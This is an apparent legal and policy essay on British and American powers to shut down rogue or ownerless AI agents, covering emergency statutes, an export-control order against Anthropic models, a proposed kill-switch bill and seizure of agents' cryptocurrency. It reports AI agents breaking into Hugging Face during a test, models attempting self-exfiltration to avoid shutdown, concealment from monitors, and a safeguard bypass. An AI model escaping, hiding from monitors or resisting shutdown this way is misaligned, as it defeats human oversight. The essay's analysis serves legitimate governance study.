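Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ and has no regulatory powers of its own. It relies on GCHQ's statutory function of giving advice and assistance on protecting information. That function is broader than GCHQ's power to interfere with equipment, because it doesn't require a threat to national security or a serious crime. The NCSC could therefore help a small firm whose files an agent was deleting, even if the case was too minor to justify interfering with equipment, but the firm could decline the help.

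Under regulations made in 2018, sector regulators supervise the security of essential services such as energy and transport, and the Information Commissioner supervises large cloud companies. They can order improvements and impose fines of up to £17 million. But these regulations are about whether a company protects its own service, and a cloud company can have excellent security while one of its customers is attacking other people.

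The AI Security Institute has more relevant expertise but even less authority. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and one of its teams designs and tests ways to keep AI systems from undermining human control. Developers let it examine their models by agreement. The government had promised a statute for the institute, but in January 2026 the House of Lords Library found that ministers had published no AI safety legislation. A month earlier, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told a Commons committee that she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

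A statute would not necessarily change much, because Parliament could establish the institute in law without giving it the power to inspect a model or order a developer to stop.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, an article by Gevao published by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the think tank's report, which criticises the reliance on voluntary commitments from AI companies. That is a fair criticism of Britain's AI policy, but ministers also have a general emergency statute that would give them broad powers in a severe enough crisis, even though it does not mention AI.

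### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, without waiting for Parliament. Formally the King makes them on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The human welfare part of the definition fits an agent without a principal much better than the security part, since such an agent is neither at war nor a terrorist. Damage to human welfare covers loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water and energy. The damage need not be intentional, and the event can take place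 outside the United Kingdom.

Ministers must also be satisfied that the emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, that the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent. If existing law would deal with the emergency in time, they must use that instead.

Once these conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could. The Act expressly covers confiscating and destroying property, with or without compensation. Ministers could order every data centre in Britain to shut down machines running a particular program, and authorise officials to enter and do it themselves if a company refused. They would not need a suspect or any wrongdoing by the machines' owners. Of the British powers described so far, this is the only one that could deal with thousands of servers at once without a crime, a threat to national security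 or a cooperative company.

The safeguards are fairly strict. Regulations must be proportionate to the emergency, and they can't introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. Courts can strike them down because they count as secondary legislation for human rights purposes. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. They expire after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Disobeying them carries at most three months in prison.

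The main weakness is the high threshold. An agent that shut down hospital systems across a region would easily meet it. The Hugging Face intrusion would not, since it threatened no serious damage to human welfare, and neither would an agent that was copying itself from server to server but had not yet hurt anyone. Ministers could argue that an emergency was "about to occur", but they would have to believe it, and the evidence is weakest early on, when an agent is easiest to stop. The regulations also have no force abroad, so an agent with copies in Frankfurt and Singapore would lose only its British ones.

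Governments have been reluctant to use the Act. Even in the covid pandemic, ministers relied instead on public health law and a new statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020. Parliament passed that statute in less than a week, but ministers might have only hours to respond to a fast-moving agent.

In a less severe case, the government could use section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 without declaring an emergency. If the technology secretary reasonably believes it necessary for public safety or national security, she can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service. This could cut an agent off from the internet, but the section was written for telecoms companies. It may not cover a firm that only rents out servers, and suspending a whole network to stop one customer would be hard to justify.

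### American economic emergency powers

The nearest American equivalent in everyday use is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions. The president can use it after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Emergencies last a year and presidents routinely renew them, so IEEPA has no equivalent of Britain's 30-day limit.

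These powers require a foreign connection in two ways. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the power to freeze assets and ban dealings applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If a laboratory in San Francisco let an agent escape and the agent rented servers in Ohio, it would not be clear that either condition was met. The president would be in a stronger position if the agent's owner was a foreigner, or was a foreigner who had died and left it to foreign heirs. If the agent was anonymous, officials might suspect a foreign interest for months and never be able to prove it.

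A sanctions case about ownerless software shows how much the word "property" matters. Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on it, alleging that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Some of its code was built so that nobody, including its developers, could change it or switch it off. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this code was not property, because nobody could own it or keep others from using it, so the Treasury could not block it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

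The ruling binds courts in only three states, but its reasoning would apply almost exactly to a sealed agent running on a public blockchain. It would protect an agent on an ordinary server less, because a server always has an owner. If the owner is foreign, the Treasury could forbid Americans to do business with that owner. This would put pressure on a hosting company that refused to disconnect the agent, though sanctions cannot deter the agent itself.

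A provision called the Berman Amendment also bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether an AI model's answers might count as such materials, and at least one litigant has argued that they do. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had based on IEEPA, showing that there are limits to how broadly it will let presidents interpret the Act.

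Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which commentators have sometimes called an internet kill switch, lets the president close or take control of wired communications facilities, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. An accident at an AI company would not meet that test unless officials had good reason to think a hostile state was behind it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

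In June 2026 the American government switched off an AI model, using a power that few people had expected it to use. The case is the best evidence that existing law can work quickly.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

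At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied wherever the person was, including inside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter came with a threat of prosecution. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

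Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide that evening. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed with the order but was complying.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In its later tests, every model it tried, including some of its own much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had been fighting the Pentagon since early 2026 over limits on the military use of its models, and some observers suspected retaliation. Jeffrey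 Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

### The dispute over its legal basis

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules normally apply to everyone, but it can send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement as soon as it arrives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter was new in that it covered every foreigner in the world.

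Lutnick cited a rule on exports for military intelligence, which applies to users from a specified group of countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review points out that he nonetheless applied it to all foreign nationals and did not explain what the military intelligence use was. He also relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether the department had followed the consultation process that goes with that power. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, they also asked whether similar models remained available without restriction. Kessler later said that no other department had carried out a review and that "is informed" letters did not require one.

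It was less clear whether anything had been exported. When a person uses Fable from Paris, their question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model doesn't move. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The rules also count the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department had said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release.

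Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible, because the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing controlled items, and some of the model's answers might qualify. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which probably wouldn't have been necessary if the existing controls already covered it. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter was about the models and didn't mention particular answers.

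The department could also point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Giving a rival enough access might then amount to handing over part of the technology. This is the government's better argument, but it would also apply to compiled software, which the same rules exempt from this kind of control even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer it. The order was easiest to justify for foreign employees who could handle the model's weights and hardest to justify for ordinary users.

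Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises its claim that the order exceeded both the export control statute and IEEPA. Legion also argued that the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to regulate something as important as AI. The government lifted the order a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

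Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he allowed a listed group of organisations to use Mythos without a licence, as Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments, and set no criteria for doing so.

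### If the problem had been an agent

The order worked because it had a recipient who could carry it out. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, a company with a known address, staff who feared prosecution and control over the machines on which its models ran. The company carried out the order within hours, and no official touched a server. The doubtful legal basis made no difference that night because Anthropic chose to obey first and argue afterwards.

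The same method could stop some agents that have no principal. An orphaned or anonymous agent running on Fable 5 in June would have lost its model that evening, even if officials had not known it existed. Supporters of existing powers can fairly claim this as a success, although stopping one agent this way also cuts off everyone else who uses the model. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and Legion told the court that losing it threatened the company's survival.

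An agent running on a downloaded or stolen copy of a model would have kept running. Lutnick could have written to the hosting company instead. But the export rules restrict dealings with foreign persons, and an agent that rents a server in Virginia is neither foreign nor a person, so the rules would have given him little basis for demanding anything.

Rasser wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with an emergency power written for AI, one of several proposals for a new shutdown law. Until Congress does so, CISA could only ask the host to shut the agent down, whereas a British minister could order it in a grave enough emergency.

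## The view that government needs a new power to order a shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They want Congress to give officials a shutdown power written for AI, so that officials no longer have to use one written for another field.

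American law does not require developers to be able to stop their own models, and it does not clearly let the government order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to take two Anthropic models offline. It also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters want companies to be able to shut down their models, but weaker evidence that they want the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order it.

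Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, supports the bill. He points out that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. This is a reason to want an off switch, but the bill is weakest against a copy on somebody else's server.

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued for new emergency powers in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug".

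### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the director of CISA. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent or a judge's approval. CISA, whose operational orders now bind only federal agencies, could then switch off a company's main product.

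The bill applies to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. Falling cloud prices would let developers train larger models without crossing the $100 million threshold, though the secretary would have to update both definitions every year.

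Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
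- conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

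Only the rule on deaths and economic damage requires any harm. The secretary could therefore act while an agent was still easy to stop, which Britain's Civil Contingencies Act makes difficult. But the rules are so broad that a chatbot would cause a covered incident by hiding one trivial action from a monitoring program.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where it could. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after a hearing. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Failure to answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

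### An order with nobody to receive it

The secretary's order goes to "the covered entity at issue". Suppose an agent with no principal is running on a downloaded model, on a server it rents from a small company in Ohio. The company is not a covered entity, because it supplies only the machine, does not offer the model to anyone and has not earned $500 million from it. The agent has no such revenue either, and would not obey an order if it received one.

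The developer that published the model might be a covered entity if it also sells access to the model on a large scale. The secretary could send the developer an order, but the developer could not stop a copy on a machine it doesn't control. Fining the developer would not stop the copy either, and the bill tells the secretary to consider good faith and culpability when setting a fine. If the developer gave the model away and earned little from it, nobody would be a covered entity.

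The bill lists a model obtaining its own weights without permission as an example of lost control. If the model then copies itself to a rented server, the bill plainly covers the incident, but the order goes to the company that has just lost control of the model.

The bill works better for an agent that depends on a commercial model, because the secretary could have the provider suspend one account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order in June had the effect of cutting off everyone. But the secretary would still have no power to act without a covered incident. An orphaned agent that continues its late owner's task is pursuing an intended goal, and so is a sealed agent that does what its maker built it to do. Neither would be covered unless it resisted a shutdown, concealed something from a monitor, or caused unintended harm on the scale of ten deaths or $100 million.

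The bill's scope depends on how "or" is read in "developer or operator". If it is enough that the developer did not intend the goal, the bill covers an anonymous criminal who uses a commercial agent to attack a hospital. If the operator must not have intended it either, the bill leaves that case to the police. The sponsors' references to "rogue" models suggest the narrower reading, but a government that needed to act quickly would probably prefer the wider one.

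The secretary could fix some of this by rule, because the bill allows changes to the definition of "covered entity" and lists how developers release their weights as a factor to consider. A rule that added hosting companies would cover the server in Ohio. But it would also replace a $500 million revenue test with one that covered thousands of small firms, and a court might well doubt that Congress meant an "update" to go that far.

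A less prominent provision might be more useful. It would let CISA subpoena documents and testimony for the purposes of the new law, without restricting this to covered entities or particular kinds of record. CISA can't now demand a customer's payment details from an internet provider. With this power it could probably get them from a host while investigating a possible covered incident, and so learn who, if anyone, was paying for an agent.

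### Whether the bill covers the incidents behind it

The sponsors say that their bill addresses both the Hugging Face intrusion and the problem with the Anthropic models. Lieu told Reuters that the bill was for a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which may be why the main provisions fit the incident poorly.

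A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible aim, because developers often test whether a model will resist a shutdown and would test less if every bad result counted as an emergency. However, OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also compares the bill with this breach and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

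Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", and that OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. That reply doesn't cover "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. The evaluation had 898 set tasks and an automated scorer, so it was structured. The government's better argument is that the break-in took place at Hugging Face, outside the test environment, even though the agents were still taking the test. A court could accept that, but a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would have good reason to contest it. Congress could settle the question by excluding only conduct that stays within the test environment.

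The bill is no easier to apply to the Anthropic case. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws, so the model was doing what its users wanted. Nobody died, and the researchers were arguably red-teaming. If the bill had been law in June, Homeland Security might still have needed the export rules.

The bill has made little progress since the summer. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January. A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced,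 it would stop states from adding their own requirements on those subjects, and Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones.

### Sobel's amendment

British campaigners proposed sending the order to a different recipient. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the country's rules on protecting essential services and extend them to data centres. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the idea, including Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Desmond Swayne, and that ControlAI was campaigning for it.

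UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". The compromise would also have to pose a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. Nobody would have to show that a person intended the compromise. The order would go to the data centre's operator, a company that officials can find and that can cut the power.

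Data centre operators would have to prepare for this by installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure line to the minister and holding regular exercises. Failing to prepare would be an offence. If officials reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or was about to, they could close the premises and turn systems off themselves. The American bill, by contrast, lets officials inspect a company's site but leaves the shutdown to the company.

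Sobel's clause would not cover an agent without a principal that rents a server for its own purposes. The clause requires that the AI system causing the emergency be "used or deployed" by a data centre, defined as being available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. The agent is not available to anyone. The definition governs the whole clause, so the minister could not avoid it by shutting down the entire data centre.

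A minister might argue that the "AI system" is the underlying model, which many people in Britain use, rather than the single copy that the agent runs on. That argument would work for a popular model, but it is a strange reading of a clause about what is running in a particular data centre. Deleting the definition would be simpler than relying on that reading.

The clause also has smaller faults. The offence covers failures to prepare but does not clearly cover refusing to obey the shutdown order, which was presumably an oversight. Under the clause, the High Court can award compensation only if officials used their enforcement powers, so an operator that resisted the order might have a claim but one that complied at once would not. The operator that complied could still bring an ordinary legal challenge, but English courts seldom award damages in such cases.

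The Commons debated new clauses on 16 June, as recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and the bill went to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones made proposals on AI that included powers of inspection and enforcement for the AI Security Institute, which now examines models only by agreement.

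### "Cannot simply turn AI off"

*Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that peers called for an emergency shutdown power at the start of September, describing it as a "vital safety net". The government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, rejected the proposal on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off".

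A minister can't turn off all AI, since much of what British people use runs on computers abroad. That is a weaker objection to a power of last resort, because a minister may still need to turn off one server in Slough. The police can similarly close a road without being able to stop all traffic.

The government's own proposals for the same bill also make the refusal harder to understand. Clause 43 would let a minister give directions to regulated companies to reduce a risk to national security. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government proposal to extend this power to other companies whose work ministers consider essential to the economy or to daily life, and to their key suppliers. The risk must involve a computer system that the company relies on for that work. A data centre's servers could meet this test, so a minister could plausibly order the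 operator to disconnect an agent that threatened national security, even if there were no crime or human culprit.

The government also proposed "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister tell an essential company to disable or stop using a supplier's product, even if the supplier is abroad. For example, the minister could order a hospital to disconnect an AI system that had become dangerous. But the product must come from "another person", and the direction must name that supplier. An agent without a principal is not a person, so the minister would have to name the company behind its model or its server. The direction would also protect only the hospital and would not stop the agent from running elsewhere.

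Together, these proposals would give ministers part of the power they had refused in September. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the Cabinet Office's senior minister, could also exercise it, because another amendment gives the Chancellor the same functions as a secretary of state. Ministers would not get Sobel's system of equipment and rehearsals, and a direction that nobody has practised may take hours longer to carry out.

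On 19 October the government added an amendment specifically about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with further regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. An AI developer could be covered merely because a British energy company used its model or a product built on it.

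Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such a broad power, and that Britain depends on foreign models, which regulation could delay. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Those delays came before the amendment, so they do not show what effect it would have, but the higher EU figure is consistent with her worry. If an agent has no principal, the amendment would mainly help investigators learn where the agent came from.

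The bill was still not law on 30 November, when *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promised to pass it and to add a review of whether it should cover government services. The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants other countries to accept four principles, one of which is that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong "and step in". He did not announce a new power for British ministers to step in.

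### Orders to developers and orders to hosts

Developers are the better recipients for a shutdown order while they still control the system. They know how their model works, can restrict one ability or account without stopping everything, and can act in every country where they run servers. In June, Anthropic disabled its two models worldwide within hours.

Hosts are better recipients of a shutdown order than developers when the developer has lost control of the agent or is unknown. A host can disconnect even a sealed agent, because it doesn't need a password or the agent's cooperation. If a law placed the duty on whoever controls the machine, it would hardly matter that the agent has no principal.

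The difficulty is finding the machine that is running the agent. A host normally knows which customer is renting a server but may not know what the customer is running, and a protected processor can hide the program from the host entirely. Officials would have to identify the server from its traffic or payment records. If they could trace the agent only to a building, they would have to either let it run or shut down every server there.

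An agent may also copy itself faster than officials can send orders to one host at a time. Ministers could instead order every host to stop any program that matched the agent's digital fingerprint, which would be much faster until the agent learned to change its code. Sobel's secure lines and exercises would shorten the time between an order and the shutdown in either case.

Hosts would also want protection from lawsuits by customers they had disconnected by mistake. A binding order would usually give a host a good defence, but neither the American bill nor Sobel's clause expressly provides one.

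### Abuse, other customers and servers abroad

American critics first objected that the power could be abused. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns in its headline that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since the secretary must consult two other officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company appeals. But the triggers are so broad that an official who wanted to punish a company could probably find one that applied. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders, and complaints about an order would go first to the secretary who issued it.

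The sponsors can fairly reply that the government has already shut down two models without a law written for the purpose, and that some observers suspected retaliation. A statute with a procedure is better than a confidential letter under the export rules. A better statute would still let the secretary act within the hour, but each order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a few days, as a judicial commissioner must for urgent British hacking warrants.

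Shutting down a widely used model would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. The bill tells the secretary to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But these duties apply when CISA writes its general rules. An emergency order need only be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a standard that does not expressly include the damage the shutdown itself would do. Only the covered company can appeal under the bill, so a business that depended on the model could not.

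An order to a data centre could do even more damage to bystanders, since a single building may hold the records of banks, hospitals and shops. Sobel's clause limits the risk by applying only when a catastrophe is in prospect, and the minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. But it allows the minister to close a whole data centre without first considering whether disconnecting one machine would be enough. A requirement to use the narrowest order that would work would hardly hinder officials in an emergency if they knew which server to disconnect. If they didn't, they would at least have to tell Parliament why they had closed the building.

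Foreign hosting is the hardest objection to answer. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. If a British minister closed every data centre in the country, an agent running in Virginia could still attack British hospitals over the internet. The United States is better placed because many of the large developers and cloud companies are American and can shut down their own machines overseas. Even so, an American order would have little effect on a small host in a country with no such law, and an agent would need only one such host to keep running.

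## Whether the state can seize what the agent holds

An agent that has moved to a country with no shutdown law still has to pay for its server, unless it runs on hijacked machines. If officials can take its money, they may be able to stop it without reaching the machine, and they could use the money to compensate its victims. To seize the money lawfully, they need a legal claim to it and someone who can move it. If the agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet, it can spend the money even though it owns nothing, and the money's owner may be unable to spend it.

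### Title and control

An AI system cannot own property because ownership is a legal right, and only legal persons have rights. Much of the recent case law comes from Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who has sought patents and copyright for things he says his AI systems produced on their own. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025, published by Justia), a federal appeals court refused him copyright in a picture because he had named a machine as its only author. The court wrote that "[m]achines do not have property" and noted that the Copyright Act presumes a machine has an owner. The judges were interpreting one statute, but the remark reflects the general position. Thaler also lost in Britain. *Supreme Court rules that AI system cannot be named as inventor*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, explains that his system DABUS is not a legal person and "cannot own any property".

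An agent can still control money. Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins in it. A thief who copies the key gains control but not legal title. Similarly, an agent that generates its own key inside a sealed processor has sole control of the coins, but title belongs to someone else or to nobody.

Who owns the money depends on where it came from. Money that the agent's owner put into the wallet still belongs to the owner or the owner's estate. Victims of a theft can usually claim their coins back, although this gets harder once the coins have passed to an honest buyer. Ownership of payments for the agent's work is less clear. They probably belong to the agent's owner, even if that owner is anonymous, just as the coins in a vending machine belong to the machine's owner.

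Money the agent holds is ownerless only in rarer cases, such as when the maker of a sealed agent has given up all rights in the agent and its earnings. A court would then be more likely to treat a customer's payment as abandoned than as still the customer's, because the customer meant to part with the money and got the work in return. The customer might argue that ownership never passed because nobody was there to receive the payment.

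English law divided personal property into things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, so until recently it was not certain that it could be property. Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which the UK Parliament passed in December 2025 for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, something can be property even if it fits neither category. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, judges were already moving in this direction, and the Act removes the remaining doubt. The Act doesn't settle who owns a particular coin, but it makes it much easier for the state or a victim to claim one.

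### American forfeiture

The American government can sue the money itself rather than its owner. In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn filed a case against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion, which they linked to a fraud business in Cambodia. The government can sue even when the owner is unknown because, as Alexander and colleagues note, the judgment also binds absent owners.

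An agent could not defend its wallet in such a case because it has no proprietary interest in it. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, the Supreme Court held that people who contest a seizure must have such an interest in the goods.

An action against a thing is only a procedure, so the government also needs a statute that entitles it to the property. The main one is the civil forfeiture statute, 18 U.S.C. § 981, which covers money involved in laundering and the proceeds of many other offences, including computer hacking and wire fraud. Prosecutors don't need to convict anyone. They only have to show that the money is more likely than not connected with an offence.

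That requirement is hard to meet when an agent has no principal, because most of these offences depend on what some person knew or intended. Suppose such an agent breaks into a bank's computers and moves $1 million to its own wallet. If nobody intended the theft, there may be no offence, and so no criminal proceeds to forfeit. The bank can still sue to get its money back. If the agent instead earned the $1 million by writing advertisements, there is no victim to sue for it, and the government has no claim under section 981.

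In practice, the government might keep the money anyway. Officials can seize property on probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, and then advertise the seizure on a government website. If nobody files a claim, they can ask the court for a default judgment. For most property worth up to $500,000, the agency can declare the forfeiture without a judge. The agent can't file a claim, and an heir who has never heard of the wallet won't file one. So the gap in the law might go unnoticed if officials honestly believed that a person was behind the theft. If they knew that no person was behind it, they could not properly allege an offence.

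### British civil recovery

Britain's equivalent is civil recovery under Part 5 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. The National Crime Agency and certain other bodies can recover property obtained through "unlawful conduct", meaning conduct that breaks the criminal law. They must prove their case on the balance of probabilities and show what kind of crime the property came from, but they need not identify who committed it.

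This has the same problem as American forfeiture, since an unintended break-in may not be a crime. The High Court procedure also requires the agency to sue a person it thinks holds the property. If the only key is inside a sealed processor, the agency may have nobody to sue.

Provisions on cryptoassets that took effect in April 2024 partly avoid this second problem. Officers can search for and seize devices or papers that might give access to coins, and can move the coins to their own wallet. Magistrates can then order forfeiture. They can also freeze a wallet if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it contains the proceeds of crime, or money that a person intends to use for crime. But a freezing order works only on a wallet that a company with a connection to the United Kingdom administers for its customer, so it does not cover a wallet whose key the agent itself holds.

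A 2024 EU directive also lets courts confiscate property without a conviction in some cases, such as when a suspect has died or fled. But there must first have been a suspect, so the directive is of little use against an agent that nobody was directing.

### Property without an owner

Other rules give the state property without requiring a crime. In Britain, ownerless property can pass to the Crown as *bona vacantia* ("vacant goods"). This happens most often when a company is dissolved or when somebody dies without a will or close relatives.

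The rule works well for some orphaned agents. If a small company deploys a trading agent and is then struck off the register, everything the company owned passes automatically to the Crown, including its rights in the agent and the wallet. The Crown could then argue that it also owned whatever the agent earned afterwards, without having to prove that the agent had done anything wrong.

*Bona vacantia* does not help the state if the agent's owner is alive but anonymous, because unknown owners are still owners. It is also uncertain how far the rule covers things that a living person has deliberately abandoned, such as a sealed agent that its maker has disowned. The Crown may disclaim a dissolved company's property, and officials might well prefer to do so if that property included an agent that was attacking hospitals. If the Crown kept the property, it would own the agent's wallet but would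 still lack the key needed to access it.

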